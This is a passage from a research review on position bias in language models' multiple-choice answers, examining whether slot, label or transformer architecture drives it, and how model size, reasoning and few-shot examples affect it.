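All four models favoured the first option in the best tier and the second in the worst, though they switched at different points. Each colour tier had only one pair per model, so a single result could reflect those particular colours. The résumé results make this less likely because they show the same shift across four professions. The prompts asked for the name of a colour or candidate instead of a letter, so a preference for the letter "A" can't be the cause.

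The two-option equations can't produce this shift with a fixed p. They depend only on the difference between the options, which is close to zero for two excellent colours and for two terrible ones, so the same slot should win in both cases. To fit the data, p has to be positive when both options are good and negative when both are poor.

Yin and colleagues suggest that models compare each option with a standard learned in training, inflating options above the standard and penalising those below it. This produces an order effect if the comparison has more weight for the first option. Suppose both options have quality q, the standard is r, and the first option's distance from the standard gets an extra weight w. The first option then has an advantage of w(q − r), which is positive when the options are better than the standard and negative when they are worse. This rule is not a purely structural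 heuristic, because the model has to judge the content before the order can affect its choice.

Other experiments suggest that the pull of position varies. On the same questions, Phi-4 favoured the second answer in Labruna and colleagues' medium version and the first in their high version. In Buchanan and Foster's data, Qwen 3 8B's average pull towards the first portfolio was +0.3 on one set of pairs and about −1.0 on pairs drawn at random.

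With three options, some models favoured the middle. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini chose the middle colour every time in the second-worst tier, Plain, and Claude 3 Haiku did so 83% of the time in the Harsh tier. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the middle résumé in three of the four tiers. But Llama 3 8B never chose the middle colour in the Fair tier, splitting its choices evenly between the first and last. Yin and colleagues had not seen earlier reports of a middle-option preference in people or models, and they acknowledge that their account of good and poor options does not readily explain it.

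### How much the distortion matters

A defender of the tie-breaking view can accept all of this and reply that the overridden preferences are tiny. In the worked example, a model that picks a over b gives up only 0.1 when the options are worth about 5. The equations partly support this reply, because position can't override a preference stronger than its pull. But that guarantees small losses only if the pull is small. The pairs in *Fragile Preferences* can't show how large a gap order can override, because Yin and colleagues chose options that were close together.

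Their comparisons of male and female candidates show a stronger preference. With résumés from the second-best tier, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 67% of the time across both orders, but 94% of the time when she came second and only 41% when she came first. Position can therefore reverse a preference of this size. Claude 3 Haiku preferred women about as strongly in the best tier, but it still chose the woman more often in both orders, 76% of the time when she came first and 66% when she came second. Whether a preference of similar size holds in both orders thus depends on how strongly the model favors a position.

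The three main models in *Fragile Preferences* are small or low-cost and date from 2024. The quality-dependent shift also appeared in a check with Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, although it too is now old. Li and colleagues found that position bias is pronounced in models below 32 billion parameters and almost absent in thinking models, but they used questions with right answers, on which a capable model seldom faces a close call.

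Won and colleagues gave nine newer models 18 close calls, dilemmas in which two values conflict and no rule settles the matter, and asked for a single-letter answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured the same letter in both option orders on all 18 dilemmas and Claude Opus 4.8 on 11, whereas an indifferent model would do so on about six by chance. When these two models were allowed to reason, each did so on only four.

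DeepSeek's choices also became much more one-sided in that setting. Its score rose from 0.06 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 means even splits and 1 means always choosing the same side of each dilemma. Won and colleagues do not treat the second score as a measure of the model's true values, since reasoning may create a preference as well as uncover one. But the rise means that the first score is not evidence that DeepSeek was indifferent.

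## The case that larger models and longer reasoning remove the effect

Position can affect a model's answer only when the model can't settle the question from the content. More capable models can settle more questions this way, and reasoning before answering should help them settle still more. If so, position bias is a temporary weakness, and the small or older models that produced many of the highest bias figures are a poor guide to the models people will use next.

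### Accuracy by slot

The best evidence for this view is Li and colleagues' experiment on the MMLU exam. They tested eight models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and GPT-5.2, whose size OpenAI has not published. Each model answered about 14,000 English questions four times, once with the right option in each position. In one condition the model gave a letter directly, and in another the prompt included "Let's think step by step" to elicit a chain of thought.

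Li and colleagues also ran 1,425 questions from translations of the exam into four other languages, using chain of thought. The table gives the accuracy spreads in percentage points, all with thinking mode off.

| Model | English, direct | English, chain of thought | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
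| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

When the models answered directly, size was only loosely related to the spread. The smallest model had the largest spread, but Qwen3-235B's was nearly twice that of Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4's was five times that of DeepSeek-V3.2, which is less than half its size. Chain of thought cut the average spread from about 8 points to about 3.5. The remaining spreads followed size more closely, from 5.1 for the smallest model to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. The spread did not shrink for two models, as GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4.

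The results in other languages are less consistent. With 1,425 questions, a spread of about two points can arise by chance, but GPT-5.2's spread of 20.8 in Chinese can't. Models that are weaker in a language will have more close calls in it, which could explain a general rise, but not why Qwen3-32B had a spread of 29.5 in Arabic when the much smaller Qwen3-8B had 10.7. Badly formed replies may be part of the reason, since Li and colleagues count them as errors, and Labruna and colleagues found them more often in one order than in the other.

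Li and colleagues call thinking models "nearly immune" to position bias, but they tested thinking mode on only two models, both from DeepSeek. Turning thinking on made DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy more even across positions. DeepSeek-V4's accuracy was already almost even, so there was little bias to remove, and its overall accuracy fell with thinking on. Li and colleagues suspect the model overthought simple questions.

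They also looked at how thinking helps on a related task, where a model answers a question from 20 documents, only one of which contains the answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking on 65 questions. Without thinking, it had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of these, and in another 28% it had cited documents but missed the most relevant one. The remaining cases had no clear explanation. So in most cases, thinking helped the model use the content. In the two-option equations, that corresponds to a larger k·d and doesn't require a smaller p.

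### When high accuracy leaves little room

Results on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) also support the hopeful view. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight thinking models 1,037 past questions with five options each, first with the options in their original order and then shuffled. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before shuffling and 98.7% after, and no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.8 points. No model had a statistically significant preference for any letter. The six models Ku classifies as frontier models changed their answers on 0.5% to 6.2% of the questions. The other two, small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, changed theirs on 25% to 30%.

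These percentages count only questions that a model got right in one order and wrong in the other. They exclude switches between two wrong answers, so the true flip rates could be higher.

The comparison also favours accurate models. Ok and colleagues point out that accuracy limits how many answers can change between orders, because if a model gives two different answers to an item, at least one must be wrong. A model that is right 98% of the time in each of two orders can change its answer on at most 4% of items. At 60% accuracy, it can do so on up to 80%.

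It is fairer to compare models only on the questions they got wrong at least once. Ku's accuracies and counts imply the following figures:

| Model | Wrong in at least one order | Of these, right in the other order | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 7 | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 27 | 11 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38 | 25 | 66% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 46 | 32 | 70% |
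| QwQ-32B | about 102 | 64 | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 599 | 308 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 512 | 259 | 51% |

The gap between large and small models mostly disappears on the questions each model found difficult. GPT-5 changed its answer on far fewer questions than the 7B model, mainly because it found far fewer of them difficult. Three of the six frontier models were less stable on their difficult questions than the two small models were on theirs. The most accurate models had very few difficult questions, so their percentages are rough.

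Not all of these changes are due to order. Ku attributes the small models' changes to chance because their gains and losses nearly balance. The 7B model answered 150 questions correctly only in the original order and 158 only in the shuffled order. But a positional rule could produce the same balance. If a model picked whatever was in slot A when it was unsure, a random shuffle would move the right answer into A about as often as out of it.

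In a separate, more convincing test from the same study, Ku asked each question five times in the same order. The 7B model gave the same answer every time on only 35% of questions, compared with 93% for GPT-5. Random variation could therefore account for most of the changes in both models' answers. The LSAT results show that order hardly affects accuracy, but they can't show how position affects a model's answers when it is unsure.

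Ku also switched thinking off in the two models that allowed it. GPT-5's error rate rose from 1.2% to 4.5%, and Claude Opus 4's from 2.1% to 4.6%. Thinking therefore reduces the number of questions on which position could matter. But Ku did not shuffle the options with thinking off, so we don't know how thinking changes the effect of option order in these models. Long reasoning is not enough by itself to remove the effect, since the two small models also reason at length and still show it.

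### Questions without a clear answer

Exam questions are an easier test of the view that larger models and longer reasoning remove the effect than judgments of quality are, because a model can often work out the answer to an exam question. In *PerSo*, models judged which of two replies had changed a Reddit user's mind. Three models, Gemma 27B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, leaned clearly towards the second reply, and none of them was among the smallest tested.

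Larger models seemed less prone to position bias on *PerSo*'s four-option questions, which asked what the user would believe, feel or intend after reading a reply. Gemma 4B chose option A between 40% and 52.5% of the time, depending on the question type, while most models spread their choices fairly evenly.

Each of the 200 pairs of replies appeared in only one order, so *PerSo* can't show how many judgments would change if the order were reversed. Thinking did not reliably improve the judgments, raising the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3.5 from 64% to 66.5% but lowering that of the 397-billion-parameter version from 76% to 73%. If thinking reduces order effects by helping a model use content, it should reduce them less on tasks like this one, where it doesn't reliably improve accuracy.

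*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models were much steadier on factual questions than on pairs of answers that people had ranked by preference, where they favoured the last option. The paper suggests that these models have learned to treat earlier text as reasoning and later text as a conclusion. But DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a similar bias, so training a model to reason can't be the whole cause.

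### When reasoning makes answers less stable

Some experiments directly contradict the view that larger models and longer reasoning remove the effect. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) compared a 9-billion-parameter model with thinking on and off, using questions from BBQ. BBQ is a test of social stereotypes that often asks about two groups, such as rich people and poor people, without giving enough information to choose between them. The researchers asked each question twice, with the two options swapped the second time.

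The model's flip rate across the test's eleven categories was between 40% and 67% with thinking on and between 18% and 27% with thinking off, a statistically significant difference in every category. The paper concludes that the reasoning process causes the instability. Some of the extra flips may be random, since a long chain of reasoning has more points at which it can go a different way. Even so, if longer reasoning removed the effect, turning thinking on should have lowered the flip rate.

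*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) similarly reports that position bias on individual questions rose as the reasoning got longer in 12 of its 13 configurations.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* estimated the effect of position itself, p in the equations. In small models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, the estimate was larger with chain of thought than without it. This estimate is more direct evidence of a position effect than a flip rate, which can also rise when the options become harder to tell apart.

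Research on other biases gives no reason to expect that longer reasoning removes bias in general. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen on a range of cognitive biases, with thinking limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. No model's bias fell reliably as it reasoned more. No reasoning model in any of the four families was less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart.

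### How both results can be true

The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Li and colleagues compared average accuracy by slot, while the contrary studies looked at individual questions or at the pull toward particular slots. Suppose a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 four-option questions. On each of the other 20, it always picks the same slot, whatever that slot contains. The table shows its accuracy as the right answer moves through the slots.

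| Slots picked on the 20 questions | Right answer in A | In B | In C | In D | Spread | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on all 20 | 100% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20 points | 20% |
| Each slot on 5 | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0 points | 20% |

The flips in the second row cancel out because the model favours different slots on different questions. If reasoning moved a model from the first row to the second, its spread would fall from 20 points to zero, but no answer would become more stable. Even a model that averages 90% over four arrangements could flip on up to 40% of items with no spread, if it got each of those items wrong in just one arrangement and the errors were divided evenly among the slots. Li and colleagues' small spreads are compatible with many flips, although they rule out a strong preference for the same slot on most questions.

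Question difficulty could also explain why bias rises with reasoning length. A model is likely to reason longer about difficult questions and more likely to be unsure when it finishes. *Consider, Then Choose* found that order changes more answers when a model is less certain. Length and bias would then rise together even if reasoning had no effect on bias.

Bias can also lengthen the reasoning. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a reasoning model forms a preliminary guess as soon as it receives a problem, then tends to reflect excessively if its later reasoning conflicts with that guess. Two causal interventions supported this finding. In the tampered-research experiment, Ebadian and colleagues found that several models reasoned longer when the sound design came second, so length can also depend on order.

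*Value Leakage* (2026) studied whether a model's values distort its numerical estimates. For most models outside the Qwen family, longer reasoning was associated with less bias. But models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side of a threshold that their values disfavoured, so the paper warns against concluding that longer reasoning helps prevent bias. The same caution applies when longer reasoning is associated with more bias.

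Neither question difficulty nor a conflicting first guess can explain the BBQ result. The researchers switched thinking on and off for the same questions, so the difference can't come from the model choosing to think longer about some of them. Flips that cancel out can't explain the economic result, because that result estimates the pull of position and doesn't depend on accuracy in each slot.

Model size and task type both seem to matter. The BBQ and economic results come from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, on questions that often had no answer to work out. Size alone doesn't explain these results, because Qwen3-8B's spread on the English exam fell slightly with chain of thought, from 6.6 to 5.0. The lack of a right answer doesn't fully explain them either, because on Won and colleagues' moral dilemmas, reasoning made both Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to favour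 the same letter in both orders. The clearest increases are in small models on open-ended choices, but too few studies have varied size and task together to be confident of this.

### Does the pull itself shrink?

Position bias may be no weaker in larger models, even where reordering the options changes their answers less often. Buchanan and Foster tested this by giving models two identical portfolios labelled A and B. Llama 3.1 8B split its probability roughly 58 to 42 between the labels, while the 70B version split it roughly 87 to 13. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o put nearly all of their probability on one label.

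The two Llama splits correspond to a p of about 0.3 for the 8B model and 1.9 for the 70B model in the equations. Buchanan and Foster also estimated k, which measures how strongly each model's scores respond to differences in value. The 70B model's k was about four times the 8B model's (0.162 against 0.039), but its p was more than five times as large. Position would therefore override content over a slightly wider range of values in the 70B model.

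This calculation assumes that the pull is the same when the portfolios differ, which may not be true. Qwen 3 14B's pull, for instance, was much larger when the portfolios were identical than when one offered a higher return and the other a lower risk. However, every model preferred a portfolio that was better on both return and risk. Large models can therefore be reliable on easy choices and still have a strong pull towards one slot or label.

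Reasoning might strengthen the influence of both content and position. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) studied pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic detail, and found that thinking made models more confident in whichever answer they already favoured. This removed some disagreements within pairs and created others. If reasoning has the same effect when options are reordered, it could multiply the content term k·d and the position term p by a similar amount. Like lowering the temperature, this would not change which items flip. The flip rate would fall only if reasoning strengthened content more than position.

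GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 are no longer the newest models, and results for newer ones do not settle whether larger models and longer reasoning remove the effect. Most of gpt-6-luna's flips could be random variation. Claude Opus 5 was far more consistent than Opus 4.6 on the tampered research designs, but it was still wrong in at least one order on more than a fifth of pairs.

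## Whether the pull comes from the slot, the label or the architecture

The pull p in the equations combines a preference for the slot with a preference for the letter. The network's architecture is a third possible source, because it processes early and late text differently regardless of content. These causes have different implications for the three views. Only a preference for the slot means that the model is choosing by position. A preference for "A" could disappear if the options had other labels. A bias from the architecture would affect large models as well as small ones.

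### Separating slot from label

Researchers can separate the slot's pull from the label's by putting the labels out of order. With two options, the slot and the label normally both pull toward the first one, so p = p_slot + p_label. If the first option is labelled B and the second A, the label pulls toward the second option instead, so p = p_slot − p_label. Half the sum of the two measured values of p is p_slot, and half their difference is p_label. For example, if p were 1.4 in the ordinary list and 0.6 in the relabelled one, p_slot would be 1.0 and p_label would be 0.4.

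Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, used a version of this design for longer lists. Applied to the radiator question, which lists solar, electrical, heat and light as A to D, it makes three changes:

- Reverse only the labels. "Solar" still comes first but is now D.
- Reverse the whole lines. "Light" comes first and keeps its label, D.
- Reverse the options under fixed labels. "Light" comes first and becomes A, as in an ordinary reordering.

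A model that always picks the first slot still chooses "solar" after the first change but switches to "light" after the other two. A model that always answers "A" keeps choosing "solar" only after the second change. The first two changes both produce a list labeled from D to A, so that unusual order can't explain a difference between their results.

For PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, reversing the lines changed more answers than reversing the labels in 17 of 18 comparisons. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern. Their results on Winogrande, a test with two options per question, are unusually clear:

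| Share of answers that changed | Labels reversed | Lines reversed | Options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 89% | 4% | 100% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96% | 20% | 100% |

The 7B model followed the slot almost perfectly, while the two larger models mostly followed the label. An ordinary reordering would have made all three look identical.

### The case for the label

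In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had earlier argued that the label is the main cause. They thought a model gives some letters extra probability before the content of the options has any effect. They tested 20 models and measured how much accuracy varied with the label of the right answer. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points. It was still 5.1 when they shuffled the labels so that any letter could stand in any slot, which would have averaged out a pure slot preference. When they removed the labels, it fell to 1.0.

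But removing the labels also changed how the models answered, which may explain part of the fall in bias. GPT-3.5 had to write out its chosen option instead of a letter, and for the open models Zheng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the options' full texts. Some models, including Llama 30B and Falcon 40B, stayed uneven across slots without labels. Zheng and colleagues accept that a slot preference remains in some models, but found it irregular.

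Wei and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 seem to contradict this account, since reversing the lines changed 31% of its MMLU answers and reversing the labels changed 24%. But the two papers used different releases of the model and different measures. A flip rate includes changes that cancel out in a standard deviation. GPT-3.5 could have had a steady preference for certain letters and larger order effects that varied by question.

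Later controls don't support a single cause either. Ovcharov's relabelling of the legal questions pointed mainly to the slot, but it couldn't rule out a bias tied to the first symbol of a series, such as "A" or "1". *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports such a bias in LLaVA-v1.5-13B, which takes images as well as text. The model favoured "A" when the options were labelled A to D and "1" when they were labelled 1 to 4, even when the labels ran in reverse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed both slot and label bias.

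### Longer lists

The evidence for order is stronger in long lists. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models between 5 and 160 numbered candidates, with the right answer equally likely to be in any position. As the lists grew, the models chose more often from the front. In one task, picking a patient's diagnosis from 160 candidates, Qwen3-30B chose from the first fifth of the list 46% of the time, Phi-4-mini 69% and Llama 3.1 8B 81%.

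Since early candidates normally have low numbers, the models might have preferred low numbers. Lin and colleagues tested this by reversing the numbering, so that the first candidate had the highest number. The bias towards early candidates remained in all three tasks where they tried this, which suggests that it comes from the candidates' order rather than their numbers.

They also recorded which wrong candidate the model rated highest, then inserted the right answer at different points while keeping the wrong candidates fixed. The later the right answer appeared, the more often the model stayed with the wrong candidate. The models still responded to the right answer when it was below the top of the list, whereas a model that always took the first option would have ignored it there.

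The drift can occur without a stronger pull in longer lists. The right answer's lead over the best wrong candidate shrank as candidates were added, and for Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-mini it became negative on HotpotQA, where the task was to pick the relevant passage. In the two-option equations, the same p decides more cases when d is smaller. This fits the view that position settles close calls, though many of these calls were close only because the list was long.

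Prompt length explains little of the accuracy loss. On the diagnosis task, adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text lowered the three models' accuracy by at most 8.5 percentage points, whereas going from 5 candidates to 160 cut Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 85% to 9%. The accuracy of GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, fell from 98.5% with 5 candidates to 49% with 640, though accuracy alone can't show whether its choices also moved to the front of the list.

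### When models write the questions

A model that writes a multiple-choice question can put the right answer in any position. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, asked ten models to write questions on school subjects and news articles. On the school subjects, Llama models tended to put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all the models put it at D too rarely.

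Tang and colleagues then dropped the labels and asked for four unlabelled options plus the text of the right one. If a preference for certain letters had caused the uneven placement, it should have evened out. Instead, nine of the ten models put the right answer first more often than before:

| Right answer placed first | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 28.5% | 55.2% |
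| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 19.9% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.9% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.4% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.2% | 10.8% |

Tang and colleagues conclude that labels suppress an underlying preference for the first position. This explanation fits DeepSeek-Reasoner better than Gemini 3 Pro, whose share of right answers in first position rose only to about a quarter, which is what even placement would give. Gemini 2.5 Flash instead put 48.5% of its right answers third.

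When a model writes its own answer options, it may put the right one first because it needs that answer before it can invent plausible wrong ones. This habit doesn't necessarily make it pick the first option in a list it didn't write.

The study also found that a small classifier could predict the right answer's position better than guessing would, using a model's internal state during the question, before the model had written any options. Tang and colleagues then altered that state in Llama 3.2 3B, using the average difference in state between questions with answer A and questions with answer B. This moved the answer from A to B in up to 22% of 200 questions, compared with 8% to 10% for random changes of the same size. The alteration sometimes produced a different question, so it did not affect position alone.

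### How the architecture favours some tokens

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and update the vectors in a series of layers. The attention step in each layer combines information from different tokens. It compares a token's vector with the others, turns the resulting scores into weights with softmax, and computes a weighted average. A causal mask restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it, so that the model learns to predict the next token without seeing it.

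The mask gives early tokens an advantage that builds up over the layers. Suppose a list has four options of one token each, and every token attends equally to all the tokens the mask allows. The table shows how much each option contributes to the fourth token's vector.

| Layers | First option | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
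| 3 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

After one layer, the four options contribute equally to the fourth token's vector. But the first option also makes up half of the second option's vector and a third of the third option's. The next layer averages these vectors at the fourth token, so the first option is counted again through each of them. The fourth option is counted only through its own vector, because earlier tokens can't attend to it.

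*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result that doesn't assume equal attention. If the network's weights stay within certain bounds, the first token's share approaches 1 as the number of layers grows. The proof needs softmax because it never gives a visible token an attention weight of exactly zero, so every route back to the first token keeps some weight.

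Position encodings, which mark where each token stands, tend to have the opposite effect, favouring nearby tokens. One type, the decay mask, subtracts a constant m times the distance between two tokens from their attention score, so attention within a layer falls roughly as e^(−m × distance). Rotary encoding, a popular alternative, rotates the vectors by an angle that depends on position. Wu and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, rotary encoding also favours nearby tokens, though much more weakly.

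The two tendencies compete. Wu and colleagues estimate that, with a decay mask, the most influential token is about t/(e^m − 1) tokens back, where t is the number of layers and m is the strength of the decay. Adding layers therefore moves it further back, while stronger decay moves it closer. For m = 0.1, it is about 95 tokens back with 10 layers and 285 with 30.

Wu and colleagues tested the theory on small networks that contained little besides attention and had to find the label of a matching item among eight. Even when the training data favoured no position, deeper networks did better on items near the start. When the data favoured the first and last items, networks with position encodings learned both preferences, but a network with only a causal mask learned just the preference for the first item. Training data can therefore add a position bias, but only one that the architecture can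 represent.

### What happens in full-sized networks

In real language models, influence doesn't collapse onto the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute this to residual connections, which add each token's previous vector to the output of the attention step, so the final token keeps some of its own content from layer to layer. Adding these connections to the theory often produces a U-shaped profile, in which early and late tokens have more influence than those in the middle. It also cuts the average gap between predicted and measured influence by about 85%.

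Part of this tilt exists before training. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) found a U shape in GPT-2 and Qwen2 networks with random weights. In Qwen2, the shape was almost the same with and without rotary encoding. A trained Qwen2 kept the broad shape but also had sharp local peaks.

Measurements inside trained models at first seem to contradict the idea that depth favours early tokens. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) studied how GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B predict the next word. They moved a ten-word window along a text so that the same words passed through every position, then estimated how much each position contributed to the prediction at each layer. The last two positions accounted for about 30% to 40% of the contribution in early layers, and the last position alone accounted for nearly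 all of it in the final layer. The first positions had a small advantage that faded with depth. Scrambling the words hardly changed these patterns.

However, the two results concern different quantities. Wu and colleagues trace how much of each original token ends up in the final vector, while Rahimi and colleagues measure which position holds the useful information at a given layer. A transformer predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, so useful information from an early word has to reach that position by the final layer. The last position can therefore gain weight while the start of the text keeps its influence.

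### From influence to choice

Even a strong bias towards early tokens would not by itself lead a model to choose the first option, because the options are not at the start of the prompt. The question and any instructions come before them, and a cue such as "Answer:" comes after. Chowdhury argues that smaller U shapes also form between boundaries within a text, which could make the theory relevant to lists, but the supporting measurements used documents joined together, not answer options.

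The architecture might give the first option the extra weight w that Yin and colleagues propose, but the option's content would still determine whether that weight counted for or against it.

A model can choose early options too often even when it gives more attention to later ones. Phi-4-mini did this in Lin and colleagues' lists of 80 passages, and Llama 3.1 8B also chose early passages too often while spreading its attention fairly evenly. Attention and position bias seem more closely linked in simple retrieval, where a model only has to find a match rather than compare candidates to choose the best one. *Mitigate Position Bias in Large Language Models via Scaling a Single Dimension* (2024) traces much of the position bias to attention weights when a model has to look up one key among 50 key-value pairs.

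The architecture also can't explain why similar models have different preferences. The Llama 2 models all use a causal mask, but on Winogrande the 7B model followed the slot and the 13B model followed the label. The mask may help explain why order affects a model at all, but the preference for a particular slot or letter must depend on something else, most plausibly what each model learned in training.

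## Whether examples teach the model to favour a slot

A model may learn to prefer a slot during training. The solved examples in a prompt might also create such a preference, or strengthen one that the model already has. The claim that examples strengthen positional shortcuts covers both of these different effects.

If examples amplify a model's existing lean, a model that leans towards A will lean further towards A, wherever the right answers appear in the examples. In the two-option equations, this multiplies p by a number above one. If the model instead learns the pattern of answer positions from the examples, it will lean towards the slot where the right answers were. The equations represent this by adding an amount whose sign depends on the pattern.

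Amplifying and teaching look alike when the pattern points to the slot the model already favours, but they have opposite results when it points to the other slot. Suppose a model has p = 1 in favour of the first slot, amplifying would double p, and teaching would move p by 2 towards the slot in the pattern. The table shows how often the model would then choose the first of two equally good options.

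| Right answers in the examples | If examples amplify | If examples teach |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 73% | 73% |
| Always first | 88% | 95% |
| Half first, half second | 88% | 73% |
| Always second | 88% | 27% |

Only the last two rows can clearly separate the effects. Examples may also make the task clearer, which raises k and makes order matter less regardless of the pattern.

### An early version of the claim

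Ranaldi and Zanzotto (2023), in *HANS, are you clever?*, tested four open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on four sets of everyday reasoning questions, moving the right answer to first or last place. Without examples, every model did better when the right answer came first and worse when it came last. On one set, Alpaca's accuracy was 36.2% in the original order. It rose 11.7 points when the right answer came first and fell 9.2 points when it came last.

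In their abstract, Ranaldi and Zanzotto hypothesise that models use structural heuristics, "strengthened by including significant examples in few-shot scenarios". This seems to mean that examples make the shortcut stronger. But in their conclusion, they write that examples strengthened "this notion", which would mean the hypothesis itself. Adding one randomly chosen solved question to the prompt reduced the effect of order, which supports the second reading. However, they warned that an example very similar to the test question could itself become a misleading cue.

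The experiment is therefore evidence against amplifying, at least in models of that period. It provides little evidence about teaching, because a single example can hardly establish a pattern.

### Five examples on a general exam

Li and colleagues repeated their MMLU experiment with five examples in the prompt. The table gives the accuracy spreads in percentage points, with the earlier results for comparison. In the chain-of-thought condition, the examples included written-out reasoning.

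| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Chain of thought, no examples | Chain of thought, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
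| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

When the models answered directly, examples greatly increased the spread in three and reduced it by 0.4 to 4.4 points in the other five. The largest change was in Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy with five examples was 56.9 points lower when the right answer was B than when it was A. With chain of thought, examples reduced the spread in five models, barely changed it in two, and more than doubled it in GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues call the influence of examples on the largest models marginal, which is true of the direct answers but not of GPT-5.2 with chain of thought.

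It is unclear whether the examples caused the three large increases by amplifying an existing bias or by teaching a new one, because Li and colleagues describe the examples in two ways. In discussing the results, they say that the right answers in the examples may not be evenly spread over the letters, in which case the models could have learned the imbalance. In their conclusion, they instead warn that "enforcing a uniform distribution" of letters in the examples may make the bias worse. If the letters were balanced, the models had no imbalance to learn, and amplification would be the likelier cause.

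The examples come from earlier work by Chung and colleagues on the FLAN family of models, and Li and colleagues don't print them. Five right answers can't be divided equally among four letters, so any set of five must be at least slightly uneven. But a set with one extra B is very different from a set in which every answer is B, and without the answer key readers can't attribute the result to either effect.

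### Two results that point in opposite directions

The clearest case of amplifying seems to come from a medical model. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Google, on 4,183 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. A was the right answer to 32.2% of them. The model chose A 45.9% of the time without examples and 76.0% with three. Its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 35.7%, only slightly above what it would have scored by always answering A.

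Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the model picked up spurious patterns from the examples, which would mean the examples taught it to favour a slot. But they don't report which letters were correct in the three examples. If all three were A, the model may have learned to answer A. If they were B, C and D, the examples must have strengthened a preference the model already had. The researchers planned a version with the answer letters balanced, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but they give no results for it.

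Part of the preference for A may also come from how the researchers read the replies. They took the first valid letter in each reply as the answer, which can mistake the word "A" for a choice. When they instead compared the probabilities of the four letters, with no examples in the prompt, the model's letter bias almost disappeared. They did not repeat that comparison with examples.

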